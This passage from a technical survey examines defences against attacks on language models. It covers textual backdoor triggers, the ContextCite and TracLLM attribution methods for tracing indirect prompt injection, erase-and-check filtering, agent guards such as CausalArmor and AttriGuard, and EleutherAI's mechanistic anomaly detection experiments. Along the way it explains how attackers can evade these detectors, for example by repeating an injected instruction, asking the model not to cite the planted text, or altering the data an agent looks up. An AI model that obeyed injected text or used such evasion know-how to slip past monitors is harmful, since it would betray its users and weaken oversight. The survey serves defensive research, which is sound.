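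AttDef was not designed for these attacks, and Li and colleagues limit their claims to fixed, inserted triggers. Defending against style triggers requires changing the whole text. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) reports that translating a text into another language and back, or altering its sentence structure, removed many syntactic triggers. But *CL-Attack* (2024) found that translation greatly reduced, but did not eliminate, the success of a backdoor triggered by a mixture of languages. It also warned that an attacker could use the traces left by translation as a trigger.

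## Removing parts of a language model's prompt to find injected text

Language models often answer questions from text that neither the user nor the developer wrote. An assistant may search the web, read a user's e-mails or open a PDF, and add what it finds to the prompt. Anyone who can edit one of those sources can influence the model without changing its training or the user's request. They may insert an instruction for the model to follow, which is called indirect prompt injection, or a false statement for it to repeat.

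These prompts are already divided into documents, paragraphs and sentences, so a defender can remove whole passages instead of single words and measure how much the model's answer depends on each passage.

### Scoring a passage

A language model's output is a response R of many tokens, and the probability of R is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a question Q and a set of passages T, the leave-one-out score of passage i is

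φᵢ = log p(R | Q, T) − log p(R | Q, T without Tᵢ)

After a passage is removed, the model computes how likely it would have been to write the same response, without generating a new one. If removing the passage lowers that probability from 0.8 to 0.002, the score is log 400, or about 6.0. If the probability falls only to 0.78, the score is about 0.03. The score uses logarithms because long responses have very small probabilities. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003, so differences between plain probabilities would all be close to zero.

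Scoring 200 passages this way takes 201 runs of the model, each on nearly the whole prompt.

### ContextCite

ContextCite needs fewer runs because, like LIME, it removes many parts of the input at once. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, split the context into sentences and make random versions of it, keeping each sentence with probability ½. For each version, they compute the probability p of the original response and fit a linear model to the results:

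log[p/(1 − p)] ≈ b + Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. LASSO fits the weights by minimising the average squared error plus a penalty, λΣ|wᵢ|. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, which is appropriate because a statement in the response usually depends on only a few sentences. If k of d sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to k log d, so doubling the context from 100 sentences to 200 with the same k requires only about 15% more runs.

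In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough for ContextCite to produce an accurate fit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, as they summarized text and answered questions. With 32 runs, it identified influential sentences at least as well as scores based on attention, gradients or text similarity.

They then checked whether it could find planted text in prompts where an attack had worked:

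| Model | Attack | Examples | Planted text ranked first | Planted text in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Handwritten instructions | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | Optimised strings of characters | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | Instructions inside an optimised wrapper | 91 | 99% | 100% |

The paper's main text claims a rate above 95% for both handwritten and optimised attacks. That seems true only of the pooled results, and the Llama examples make up two thirds of the pool. The experiment also gives no false positive rate. ContextCite ranks the sentences of every prompt, so even a harmless prompt has a top-ranked sentence.

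### When two passages carry the same message

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt on which leave-one-out scoring fails. A user asks when a television series returns. One passage gives the date, and another instructs the model to output the same date. Suppose the model gives that date a probability of 0.96 with both passages, 0.95 with either one alone and 0.01 with neither (invented figures). Removing one passage gives a score of log(0.96/0.95), or 0.01, while removing both gives log(0.96/0.01), or 4.56.

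Removing one copy of a repeated message may not change the model's output, because the other copies remain. Duplicated words can go undetected in a text classifier's leave-one-out scores for the same reason. An attacker who can edit several pages may repeat a message even without trying to avoid detection, to make it more likely that the model reads at least one copy.

ContextCite handles this better because some of its random versions lack both passages. If either of two copies is enough to produce the answer, the linear fit gives each about half of the total effect. But the share halves with every further copy, so each of five copies gets only a sixteenth, whereas each one's Shapley value would be a fifth. On average, only one random version in 32 lacks all five copies, so a fit based on 32 versions may include none. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their linear model may fail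 when many sources contain the same information.

### How TracLLM searches groups of passages

TracLLM looks for the K passages most responsible for an answer, with K normally set to 5:

1. It divides the context into more than K groups of equal size. For 200 passages, that means eight groups of 25.
2. It scores each group by its effect on the probability of the answer.
3. It keeps the K groups with the highest scores and discards the rest.
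4. It splits each remaining group in half and repeats steps 2 and 3 until every group is a single passage.

Removing a group of passages exposes two copies of the injected text if the group contains both. But two randomly placed passages share a group only 12% of the time in the first round, and later rounds separate them anyway. TracLLM therefore also needs a score that considers groups in combination, so it estimates Shapley values by adding the groups in 20 random orders. A copy greatly increases the probability of the answer whenever it is added before the other copies.

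Wang and colleagues average only the largest 20% of these increases for each group. If five copies of a text are in separate groups, each copy comes before the other four in about a fifth of the orders, so its group still gets nearly full credit. They also run the search with two simpler scores, leave-one-out and the probability of the answer given one group alone, and take the highest result.

The methods differ greatly in the computation they need for 200 passages:

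| Method | Runs of the model | Passages read per run |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 201 | 199 or 200 |
| Each passage alone | 200 | 1 |
| ContextCite, 32 random versions | 32 | About 100 |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | 4,000 | About 100 |
| TracLLM's search with Shapley values | Up to 1,160 | About 110 at first, 5 or 6 at the end |

The figure for TracLLM comes from six rounds with up to 58 groups in total, each added in 20 orders. Because the groups get smaller from round to round, the search processes only about a ninth as much text as the direct Shapley estimate. The advantage grows with the length of the context. At 40,000 words, or 400 passages, Wang and colleagues found that TracLLM ran 18 times as fast.

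### Results on planted instructions and false text

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. In one experiment, they planted the same instruction five times in documents from MuSiQue, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and divided each document into 100-word passages. In another, they used an attack called PoisonedRAG to add five false texts per question to a database of 2.7 million texts. The system retrieved 50 texts from this database for each question in NQ, a question-answering dataset. Each method selected five passages. Precision is the share of those passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of all malicious passages that the method found.

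| Method | MuSiQue, precision | MuSiQue, recall | MuSiQue, seconds | NQ, precision and recall | NQ, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.06 | 0.04 | 9 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Shapley values, 5 or 10 orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite, 500 random versions | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
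| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

Leave-one-out found only 13% of the malicious passages in MuSiQue, as expected with five copies of the same instruction, because removing one leaves the others in place. TracLLM's recall was 0.77, close to the maximum of about 0.8. The maximum was below 1 because TracLLM could report only five passages per document, while about six were malicious because some instructions were split across two passages.

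The simplest method gives the model one passage at a time and checks how likely the answer is. On MuSiQue, it did just as well as TracLLM in a hundredth of the time. TracLLM's advantage is clearer with one planted text instead of five. Its recall was then 0.93 for instructions and 0.92 for false statements, compared with 0.84 and 0.78 for the simplest method.

Scoring each passage alone works poorly when the attack needs two texts together, for example when one defines a phrase and the other tells the model to output it. In a test of such attacks on GPT-4o-mini, this method found 14% of the planted instructions, while TracLLM found 95%. An investigator could reasonably start by scoring passages alone and run TracLLM's slower search only if removing the passages identified doesn't change the answer.

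Removing the five passages that TracLLM identified usually stopped the attack. With three planted texts, the attack success rate fell from 77% to 3% on MuSiQue and from 50% to 7% on NQ. On NQ, the model gave the attacker's answer 5% of the time even without an attack. Asking a stronger model, GPT-4o, to cite its sources worked about as well as TracLLM on NQ, with a precision of 0.88. But its precision fell to 0.50 when the planted texts included a request not to cite them.

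Wang and colleagues also prove that TracLLM finds every responsible passage if there are at most K of them and either any one is enough to produce the answer or all are necessary. A group of passages then has a positive Shapley value if it contains a responsible passage and a value of exactly zero otherwise, so the search never discards a group that contains one. The proof assumes exact Shapley values, while TracLLM estimates them from 20 orders, and in real prompts the responsible passages may be neither individually sufficient nor all necessary. Wang and colleagues take the proof as evidence that TracLLM is hard to evade, but they did not test it against an informed attacker.

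### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), removes text to get a guarantee rather than an explanation. It uses a safety filter, a classifier that labels prompts harmful or safe. An attacker may be able to fool the filter by adding a string of tokens to a harmful request, so erase-and-check runs the filter on both the original prompt and versions with up to d tokens erased. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these harmful.

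If the attacker has added at most d tokens, one of the erased versions is the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, erase-and-check must reject the altered prompt, whatever tokens were added, even by an informed attacker. With a filter that recognises 90% of harmful requests, erase-and-check is therefore guaranteed to reject those 90%, but the guarantee doesn't cover the 10% the filter misses or longer additions.

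The cost depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a d of 20, the filter has to check:

- 21 versions if the added tokens are all at the end
- up to 1,811 versions if they form one block anywhere in the prompt
- more than 10²⁰ versions if they can be scattered, which is impossible in practice.

Every extra version the filter checks adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent. Erase-and-check would then reject 2% of harmless prompts when it checks 21 versions of each, and 84% when it checks 1,811. Errors on nearly identical texts are probably correlated, so the real increase should be smaller. The paper reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the erase length grows, especially with Llama 2 as the filter. It lists running time as the main limitation.

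The guarantee also has limited use against indirect prompt injection. When someone plants an instruction in a harmless document, the instruction is the added text, and erasing it leaves a harmless prompt that the filter should accept. A defender could instead run erase-and-check on each passage to catch harmful instructions that an attacker has padded with a few tokens. But an instruction to forward a file is harmful only if the user didn't ask for it, and a filter can't determine that from a single passage.

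### Guards for agents

Injected text can do more damage when the model is an agent, meaning that it can use tools to send e-mails, edit files or transfer money. CausalArmor, a guard proposed by Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, checks each such action before it happens. It compares the influence of the user's request U with that of each untrusted span S, where a span is the result of one tool call:

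Δ(X) = [log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)]/|Y|

Y is the proposed action, C is the full context, X is U or S, and |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. CausalArmor flags a span if

Δ(S) > Δ(U) − τ

With τ at its default of zero, CausalArmor flags a span if it has more influence than the user's request. Suppose an agent writes 40 tokens of text proposing a payment, and the text has a log-probability of −10. The log-probability falls to −14 without the user's request and to −90 without a certain e-mail. Dividing each drop by 40 gives the request a score of 0.1 and the e-mail a score of 2.0, so CausalArmor flags the e-mail.

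The check needs the full context, a version without the request and a version without each span, so 200 spans would take 202 versions. Commercial models often don't provide the necessary probabilities, so a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, scores all the versions in one batch. If CausalArmor flags a span, another language model rewrites it to remove instructions. CausalArmor also deletes the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the span, because the agent may have already copied the attacker's goal into it. The agent then chooses its action again. Keeping the reasoning raised the average attack success rate from 0.29% to 1.75%.

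Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 injection tasks, and on 115 shop-assistant tasks from DoomArena. In DoomArena, the attacker is a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites product listings to suit it. The DoomArena results with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent were:

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Time on harmless tasks |
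|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 88.9% | 1.00 |
| Repeating the user's request | 65.0% | 72.7% | 1.06 |
| PiGuard, a trained injection detector | 55.1% | 5.6% | 1.16 |
| CausalArmor | 71.0% | 3.7% | 1.38 |

CausalArmor stops slightly more attacks than PiGuard and interferes much less with ordinary work. It adds 38% to the running time here, which is more than the paper's emphasis on efficiency suggests. The attacker in this test adapts to the conversation but isn't described as knowing how CausalArmor works, so the 3.7% result may not hold against one that does.

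CausalArmor also shares the weakness of leave-one-out scores. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might spread influence over several spans, but argue that this is difficult because natural-language instructions tend to concentrate influence in one place. TracLLM's experiments suggest otherwise, since repeating an instruction was enough to defeat leave-one-out scoring. Comparing spans with the user's request may help, because the request also contributes little to a hijacked action, but the decision would then depend on the difference between two numbers close to zero.

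Another guard, *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), reruns the agent instead of computing scores. It rewrites the external text to weaken anything that could act as an instruction while keeping the facts. It then replays the agent's earlier steps exactly, so that only the rewritten text can change the next action, and checks whether the agent proposes the same tool call. If the agent no longer proposes it, an instruction in the external text probably caused the original call. The comparison allows for small differences in wording because a language model's output can vary between runs.

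Across four models and two benchmarks, no attack prepared without knowledge of AttriGuard succeeded. With AttriGuard, the agents completed about 3% fewer harmless tasks and used about twice as many tokens. He et al. also tested attackers who knew the defence and could refine their text over many attempts. These attackers succeeded 6.6% of the time against AttriGuard on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defences. This is one of the more encouraging results for attribution against informed attackers, though it comes from AttriGuard's own developers.

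### Why influence is not misuse

A high score shows that a passage influenced the answer, but relevant, legitimate passages should influence it too. If a user asks when a shop closes, the page with its opening hours should score highest. Every method in this section therefore needs another rule to separate attacks from normal use.

With ContextCite, a person inspects the top-ranked sentences and decides whether any were injected. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York. The top-ranked sentence was a true one about a protester who had set himself on fire, rather than the planted string. This ranking may well have been correct, because the model refused even without the attack.

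TracLLM starts from an answer that a user, a fact-checker or another detector has already found to be wrong. This rules out most legitimate passages, but wrong answers aren't always caused by attacks. For example, Google's AI search suggested putting glue in pizza sauce, which Wang and colleagues trace to a joke on Reddit.

CausalArmor's rule is that the user's request should influence an action more than any untrusted text does. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) show how this rule can fail. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and the agent looks up her account number. The number strongly influences the transfer, even though the user chose the recipient. Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases in which the action was the same whether the user supplied such a detail or left the agent to get it from a legitimate tool. They also tested a version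 in which the action was unauthorised, such as a transfer to Mallory.

They measured the user's influence minus that of the untrusted text, so a lower score looks more like an attack. Moving the detail to the tool lowered the score in all 24 cases, by an average of 1.18 with Llama-3.3-70B as the scoring model and 1.01 with Gemma-3-12B. Unauthorised actions scored lower still, by 0.53 and 0.46. The harmless change therefore moved the score about twice as far as the harmful one, and no threshold separated the two kinds of action well:

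| Scoring model and threshold | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, τ = 0 | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Llama, no false alarms | 0% | 25.0% |
| Gemma, τ = 0 | 72.9% | 91.7% |
| Gemma, no false alarms | 0% | 37.5% |

Ahad and colleagues reconstructed the score from the CausalArmor paper because the code was unavailable, and they chose cases that would expose the problem, so their results don't estimate everyday false alarm rates. A false alarm also does limited harm in CausalArmor because it leads to a rewrite instead of a refusal. The rewriting model sees the user's request and the proposed tool, and can leave Alice's account number in place. This may explain how CausalArmor completes nearly as many harmless tasks as an undefended agent. It also means that CausalArmor relies largely on the rewriting model, rather than the attribution score, to tell facts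 from instructions.

AttriGuard's test is also meant to let external text supply facts but not decide what the agent does. But on Ahad and colleagues' matched cases, it blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. AttriGuard automatically accepts an action that exactly matches the one in the rerun, and 58% of the unauthorised actions passed this way, compared with 29% of the authorised ones. It checked the remaining actions more closely and blocked 85% of the unauthorised ones and 66% of the authorised ones.

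AttriGuard's results were better when Ahad and colleagues let agents finish 14 ordinary tasks with conflicting instructions present. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 24% of runs without AttriGuard and 3% with it. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user had asked. It also blocked nine legitimate actions, and in all nine cases the user's task was not completed.

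AgentWatcher, a third guard that Ahad and colleagues tested, has a language model apply written rules to the most influential text. When the external text agreed with the user's request, the guard flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and 4 of 24 authorised ones. When the text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 48 actions, including the 24 where the agent had ignored the text and done what the user asked.

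None of these rules can detect certain attacks. If a user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, anyone who can edit the file can add a task, and He and colleagues explicitly exclude such requests from what AttriGuard should catch. Similarly, if an attacker changes Alice's account number in the place where the agent looks it up, the text contains no instruction to weaken or remove, and the false number influences the transfer exactly as much as the correct one would. The agent would have to check the number against a second source.

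## EleutherAI's test of attribution inside language models

The detectors described so far look for the part of an input that produced a suspicious output. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a model produced by an unusual internal process, even if the input and output both look normal.

The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. In ARC's example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. Sometimes it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, and sometimes because a thief will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The output is the same in both cases, so the output alone doesn't distinguish them. ARC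 proposes finding the normal reason for the prediction in trusted examples, where the diamond does stay in place, and then checking whether the same reason explains the prediction for a new input.

An odd input can therefore pass if the model handles it in the usual way. But a new reason can be harmless. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, a clever defence against a thief is a new reason for the diamond to appear on camera. ARC warns that a detector might flag the defence as readily as it flags tampering.

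ARC wanted to base the test on a formal explanation of the model's behaviour but had no adequate definition of one. In 2024, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried a simpler method. For each prompt, it took a set of numbers from inside a language model, then flagged prompts whose numbers were unlike those of trusted examples. The numbers were either activations, which are the values of hidden units, or estimates of how much those values affected the answer.

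### Attribution patching

The estimates came from attribution patching. Suppose that part of a model has the activation a, which may be a single number or a list, and that M is the output under study, such as the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". Replacing a with another value a′ changes the output by

M(a′) − M(a)

Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every replacement. Attribution patching multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient instead:

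M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

When a′ is zero, this estimates the effect of erasing a hidden unit. Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching* to save computation. It takes one run on each of two prompts to get the values of a and a′ for the whole model, and one backward pass to get all the gradients. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Replacing each head's output separately at each position in a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs, and Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times as fast.

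The estimate is exact only if the output changes in a straight line. For example, suppose one unit has the value u = 2, a second unit computes v = ReLU(u − 1), which is 1, and the output is M = u − v, which is also 1. Erasing the first unit has these effects:

| Path to the output | True change | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from u | −2 | −2 |
| Through v | +1 | +2 |
| Total | −1 | 0 |

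The linear estimate assumes that v falls by 2 along with u, but v stops at zero after falling by 1. The first unit produces the whole output, yet its estimated effect is zero. An estimate of zero would be correct for a small change, such as lowering u from 2 to 1.8.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that both problems in this example, levelling off and effects that cancel out, cause attribution patching to miss important components in real language models. To address this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and leave one layer at a time out of the gradient calculation, so that opposing effects can't always cancel.

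Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change, which in the example means v rather than u. They add a correction based on the second derivative of the output:

½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a)

Here H is the table of second derivatives of M with respect to a. Applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. A single step would not fix the example above, because the second derivative is zero at u = 2.

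EleutherAI's experiment came before this correction, so poor estimates may have weakened its attribution scores. But they are probably not the main problem, because the experiment changed the outputs of single attention heads, and Nanda found the estimate fairly accurate for these in GPT-2 Small. The estimate was poor for larger replacements, such as the whole residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

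### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

To test a detector, EleutherAI needed a model with two known ways of reaching an answer. It had fine-tuned "quirky" language models for this purpose in 2023. The models learned to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so a model can give the same answer for different reasons, as in the diamond example.

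A detector in that earlier work had an average AUC of 0.95, but it could have succeeded just by identifying the name in the prompt. For the 2024 experiment, EleutherAI therefore used 16 Alice-like names, which called for accurate answers, and 16 Bob-like names, which called for Bob's rule. It trained the detectors on four of the Alice-like names and tested them on the other twelve, along with twelve Bob-like names. Detection became harder on most tasks, which suggests that the earlier detector had relied partly on the names.

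EleutherAI fine-tuned the language model Mistral 7B on 12 datasets. Five involved arithmetic. The others covered the populations and hemispheres of cities, capitals, authors, science questions, the sentiment of a text, and natural language inference (NLI), which means judging whether one statement follows from another. EleutherAI excluded the capitals and authors datasets because the model did not learn clearly different behaviour for the two sets of names.

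The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, but the test questions were hard and had both Alice-like and Bob-like names. A good detector must accept a hard question with an unfamiliar Alice-like name but flag a similar question with a Bob-like one. This is a mild version of the problem with the clever defence, because normal behaviour in the test also differs from the trusted examples.

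EleutherAI compared three main kinds of features:

- activations, taken from the residual stream at different layers
- attribution effects, which estimate how the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits would change if each attention head's output were replaced, for example by its average
- probe shifts, which compare those effects with the effects on a probe, a simple linear model that predicts the final answer from an intermediate layer.

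EleutherAI also tried rephrasing the question and using a probe trained to recognise common misconceptions. Neither worked well, with average AUCs of 0.51 and 0.64 respectively.

Several rules turned the features into an anomaly score. One was the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where x is the list of features for a prompt, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features in the trusted examples. It measures distance relative to normal variation. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a shift of 5 adds a distance of 5 in the first and only 0.5 in the second. Another rule, the local outlier factor, checks whether a prompt lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours in the trusted data.

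Both rules can score a prompt as soon as it arrives. A third rule, called quantum entropy, needs a batch of unlabelled test prompts. It finds directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted data and gives those directions extra weight when scoring each prompt.

### Activations against attribution

The table gives the AUC for each task after combining the scores from different layers. The activation and joint columns use the Mahalanobis distance, the attribution column uses the local outlier factor, and the last column uses quantum entropy.

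| Task | Activations | Attribution | Both joined together | Activations, scored as a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | n/a | 0.966 | n/a | n/a |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.909 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.853 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
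| NLI | 0.568 | 0.925 | 0.468 | 0.814 |
| Science questions | 0.595 | 0.642 | 0.599 | 0.637 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.434 | 0.586 | 0.975 |
| Average | 0.871 | 0.849 | 0.850 | 0.936 |

Attribution did worse than activations on seven of the nine tasks with results for both. The averages understate the gap because the attribution average includes squaring, an easy task with no result for activations. Without it, the attribution average falls to 0.836. In a summary of the project, EleutherAI concluded that none of its attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

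The exception is NLI, where activations were barely better than chance and attribution reached an AUC of 0.925. Joining the two kinds of features gave an AUC of only 0.468 on that task, although this difference should make them useful together. The activations probably outweighed the attribution effects, since each layer has thousands of activations and only a few dozen attention heads. EleutherAI also tried averaging the two anomaly scores, which gave an AUC of 0.909 on NLI but lowered it on multiplication from 1.000 to 0.896, and the overall average was 0.843. Both methods are crude, so these results don't rule out a better way to combine the two signals.

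One practical advantage of attribution was that some of its methods depended less on the choice of layer. On the population task, the AUC for activations averaged 0.635 across individual layers but rose to 1.000 when the layers were combined. With the same scoring rule, probe shifts averaged 0.932 across individual layers and 0.948 when combined. Combining layers makes this advantage less important.

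Batch scoring raised the average for activations from 0.871 to 0.936, and nearly all of the gain came from NLI and sentiment. It did not improve attribution, whose best average was 0.852 without batches and 0.840 with them. The gain for activations may be hard to reproduce in practice, because anomalous prompts were common enough in these tests that they could noticeably change how the batch varied. If only one prompt in 1,000 were anomalous, the batch would look almost the same as a normal one.

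Another test, close to the diamond example, used only questions to which Alice and Bob would give the same answer. On these, the average AUC was 0.866 for activations and 0.841 for attribution, about the same as on questions where their answers differed. The detectors therefore didn't depend on the answer being wrong. They may still have been responding to the type of name rather than to a different way of working out the answer, because a model that behaves differently for Alice and Bob has to represent which type of name is in its input.

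All the detectors had difficulty with science questions. The correct answer was "true" for more than 95% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 95% of the hard ones. A normal test question therefore looked unlike almost everything in the trusted data, whichever name it contained.

A separate experiment suggests that the attribution features may have missed an important part of the model. EleutherAI compared prompts that differed only in the name and looked for the connections that switched the model between the two behaviours. On several tasks, an important connection ran between the MLPs of layers 30 and 31. MLPs are the parts of a layer that process each token separately, so measuring the effects of attention heads could not have revealed this connection. The negative result therefore applies mainly to attention-head effects, and features from other parts of the model might work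 better. The search itself isn't a detector, because it requires known examples of Bob's behaviour.

### Adversarial images

EleutherAI also ran a smaller experiment on image classifiers. On an ordinary classifier, the Mahalanobis distance of the activations detected adversarial examples with an AUC of around 0.8, depending on the layer. On a classifier trained to resist such examples, it did no better than chance.

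The results from attribution effects varied greatly by layer on the ordinary classifier. On the robust one, they were slightly better than chance at most layers. This fits the pattern from NLI, where attribution provided some signal that activations did not, but an AUC barely above 0.5 is too low to be useful in practice. Even the AUC of 0.8 on the ordinary classifier is modest. EleutherAI did not test the detectors against an informed attacker.

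### A second model

EleutherAI had kept Llama 3.1 8B aside to check whether its findings carried over to another model. Detection worked about as well as before on arithmetic and much worse on everything else. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, reported the results for both models and concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks. The AUCs for Llama were as follows, with the local outlier factor in the first two columns of results and quantum entropy in the third:

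| Task | Activations | Attribution | Activations, scored as a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.90 to 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Population | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Hemisphere | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| NLI | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Science questions | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The last three rows are weak evidence about the detectors, because Llama had not learned to behave differently for Alice and Bob on those tasks. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but their averages for Llama include all three. Leaving them out raises the average from 0.76 to 0.84 for activations and from 0.73 to 0.83 for attribution. The detectors therefore did better on Llama than the reported averages suggest, and the gap between the two kinds of features is small.

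That leaves population and sentiment as real failures, since Llama did learn Bob's behaviour on both. The population data were even more imbalanced than the science questions, with "true" as the answer to all of the easy Alice questions and none of the hard ones, which may have confused the detectors. The sentiment failure is harder to excuse, because switching the name strongly changed Llama's answers. Yet when the detector scored one prompt at a time, activations did no better than chance, while probe shifts reached 0.74. On Mistral, activations did better, with 0.69 against about 0.4 for probe shifts, so someone with a new model would not know in advance which to trust.

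One comparison in the 2025 paper is misleadingly favourable to attribution. For Mistral, the paper lists an average of 0.850 for attribution and 0.816 for activations with the Mahalanobis distance. The attribution figure combines layers and covers ten tasks, but the activations figure matches the average for layer 25 alone on eight tasks. EleutherAI's earlier average of 0.871 for activations is a fairer comparison because it also combines layers.

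### What made a task easy

Tasks that were hard for one detector were usually hard for others. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the results of two scoring rules applied to activations. Results from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a small number of active features, had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the raw activations. The correlation between results from attribution and activations was only 0.60. Attribution sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations failed completely, and the reverse was much less common. Attribution therefore provides some independent information, though it is the weaker signal overall.

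The best predictor of success was how far apart the Alice and Bob prompts were inside the model. Johnston and colleagues measured this at each layer as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

where the numerator is the squared distance between the average activations for the two groups, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the activations for both groups together. If the averages are 2 units apart and the total variance is 40, S is 0.1. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The main exception was science questions, probably because of the imbalance in their answers. Llama's activations were generally less separated than Mistral's.

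This helps explain the results, but a defender can't use it to tell whether a detector will work, because computing S requires labelled examples of the anomalous behaviour. EleutherAI looked for a substitute for S in the model's outputs and found only weak relationships. The variance of the output logits, which a defender could measure without such labels, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in S.

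The strength of the quirk predicted detection less reliably. Johnston and colleagues measured it by how much more probability the model gave to each character's own answers than to the other's. Weak quirks generally went with poor detection on Llama, but the sentiment task had a strong quirk and poor detection. In modular addition on Mistral, the name hardly changed the model's answers, yet the detectors separated the two kinds of prompts almost perfectly. This supports the suspicion that the detectors sometimes respond to the type of name itself. On a real system, such a detector could raise alarms about harmless differences between prompts.

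Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful when mistakes do little harm, such as when picking out unusual training examples for closer inspection. High-stakes use would require better detectors and more realistic tests. Their paper reports only AUCs, not detection rates at a low false positive rate. EleutherAI has since deprioritized this research but said it might return to the work if it found a substantially new approach.

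## Functional attribution, which compares an input with trusted examples

EleutherAI's detectors compared a model's internal values on a prompt with those on trusted prompts. Functional attribution instead compares how small changes to the model's weights affect its performance on different inputs. If the model handles two inputs in the same way, changes that worsen its performance on one should also worsen its performance on the other.

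Functional attribution flags an input if no trusted examples could account for the model's output. It grew out of influence functions, which trace a model's output to its training examples. Methods such as MISA instead look for the part of the input that produced the output.

### Leaving out a training example

The most direct way to measure how much a training example matters is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the output changes. For a training set of 50,000 images, this would take 50,000 rounds of training. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated the result without retraining. For a training example z and a test example t, the influence is

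I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which for a classifier is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. The formula has three parts:

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the parameters. It measures how hard z pulls on each parameter.
- H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the training data resist a change, so multiplying by its inverse converts the pull into a movement of the parameters.
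- ∇L(t) measures how much that movement affects the loss on t.

Removing z from the n training examples lowers its weight in the average by 1/n, so the predicted change in the loss on t is −I(z, t)/n. If this is positive, the model is predicted to do worse on t without z.

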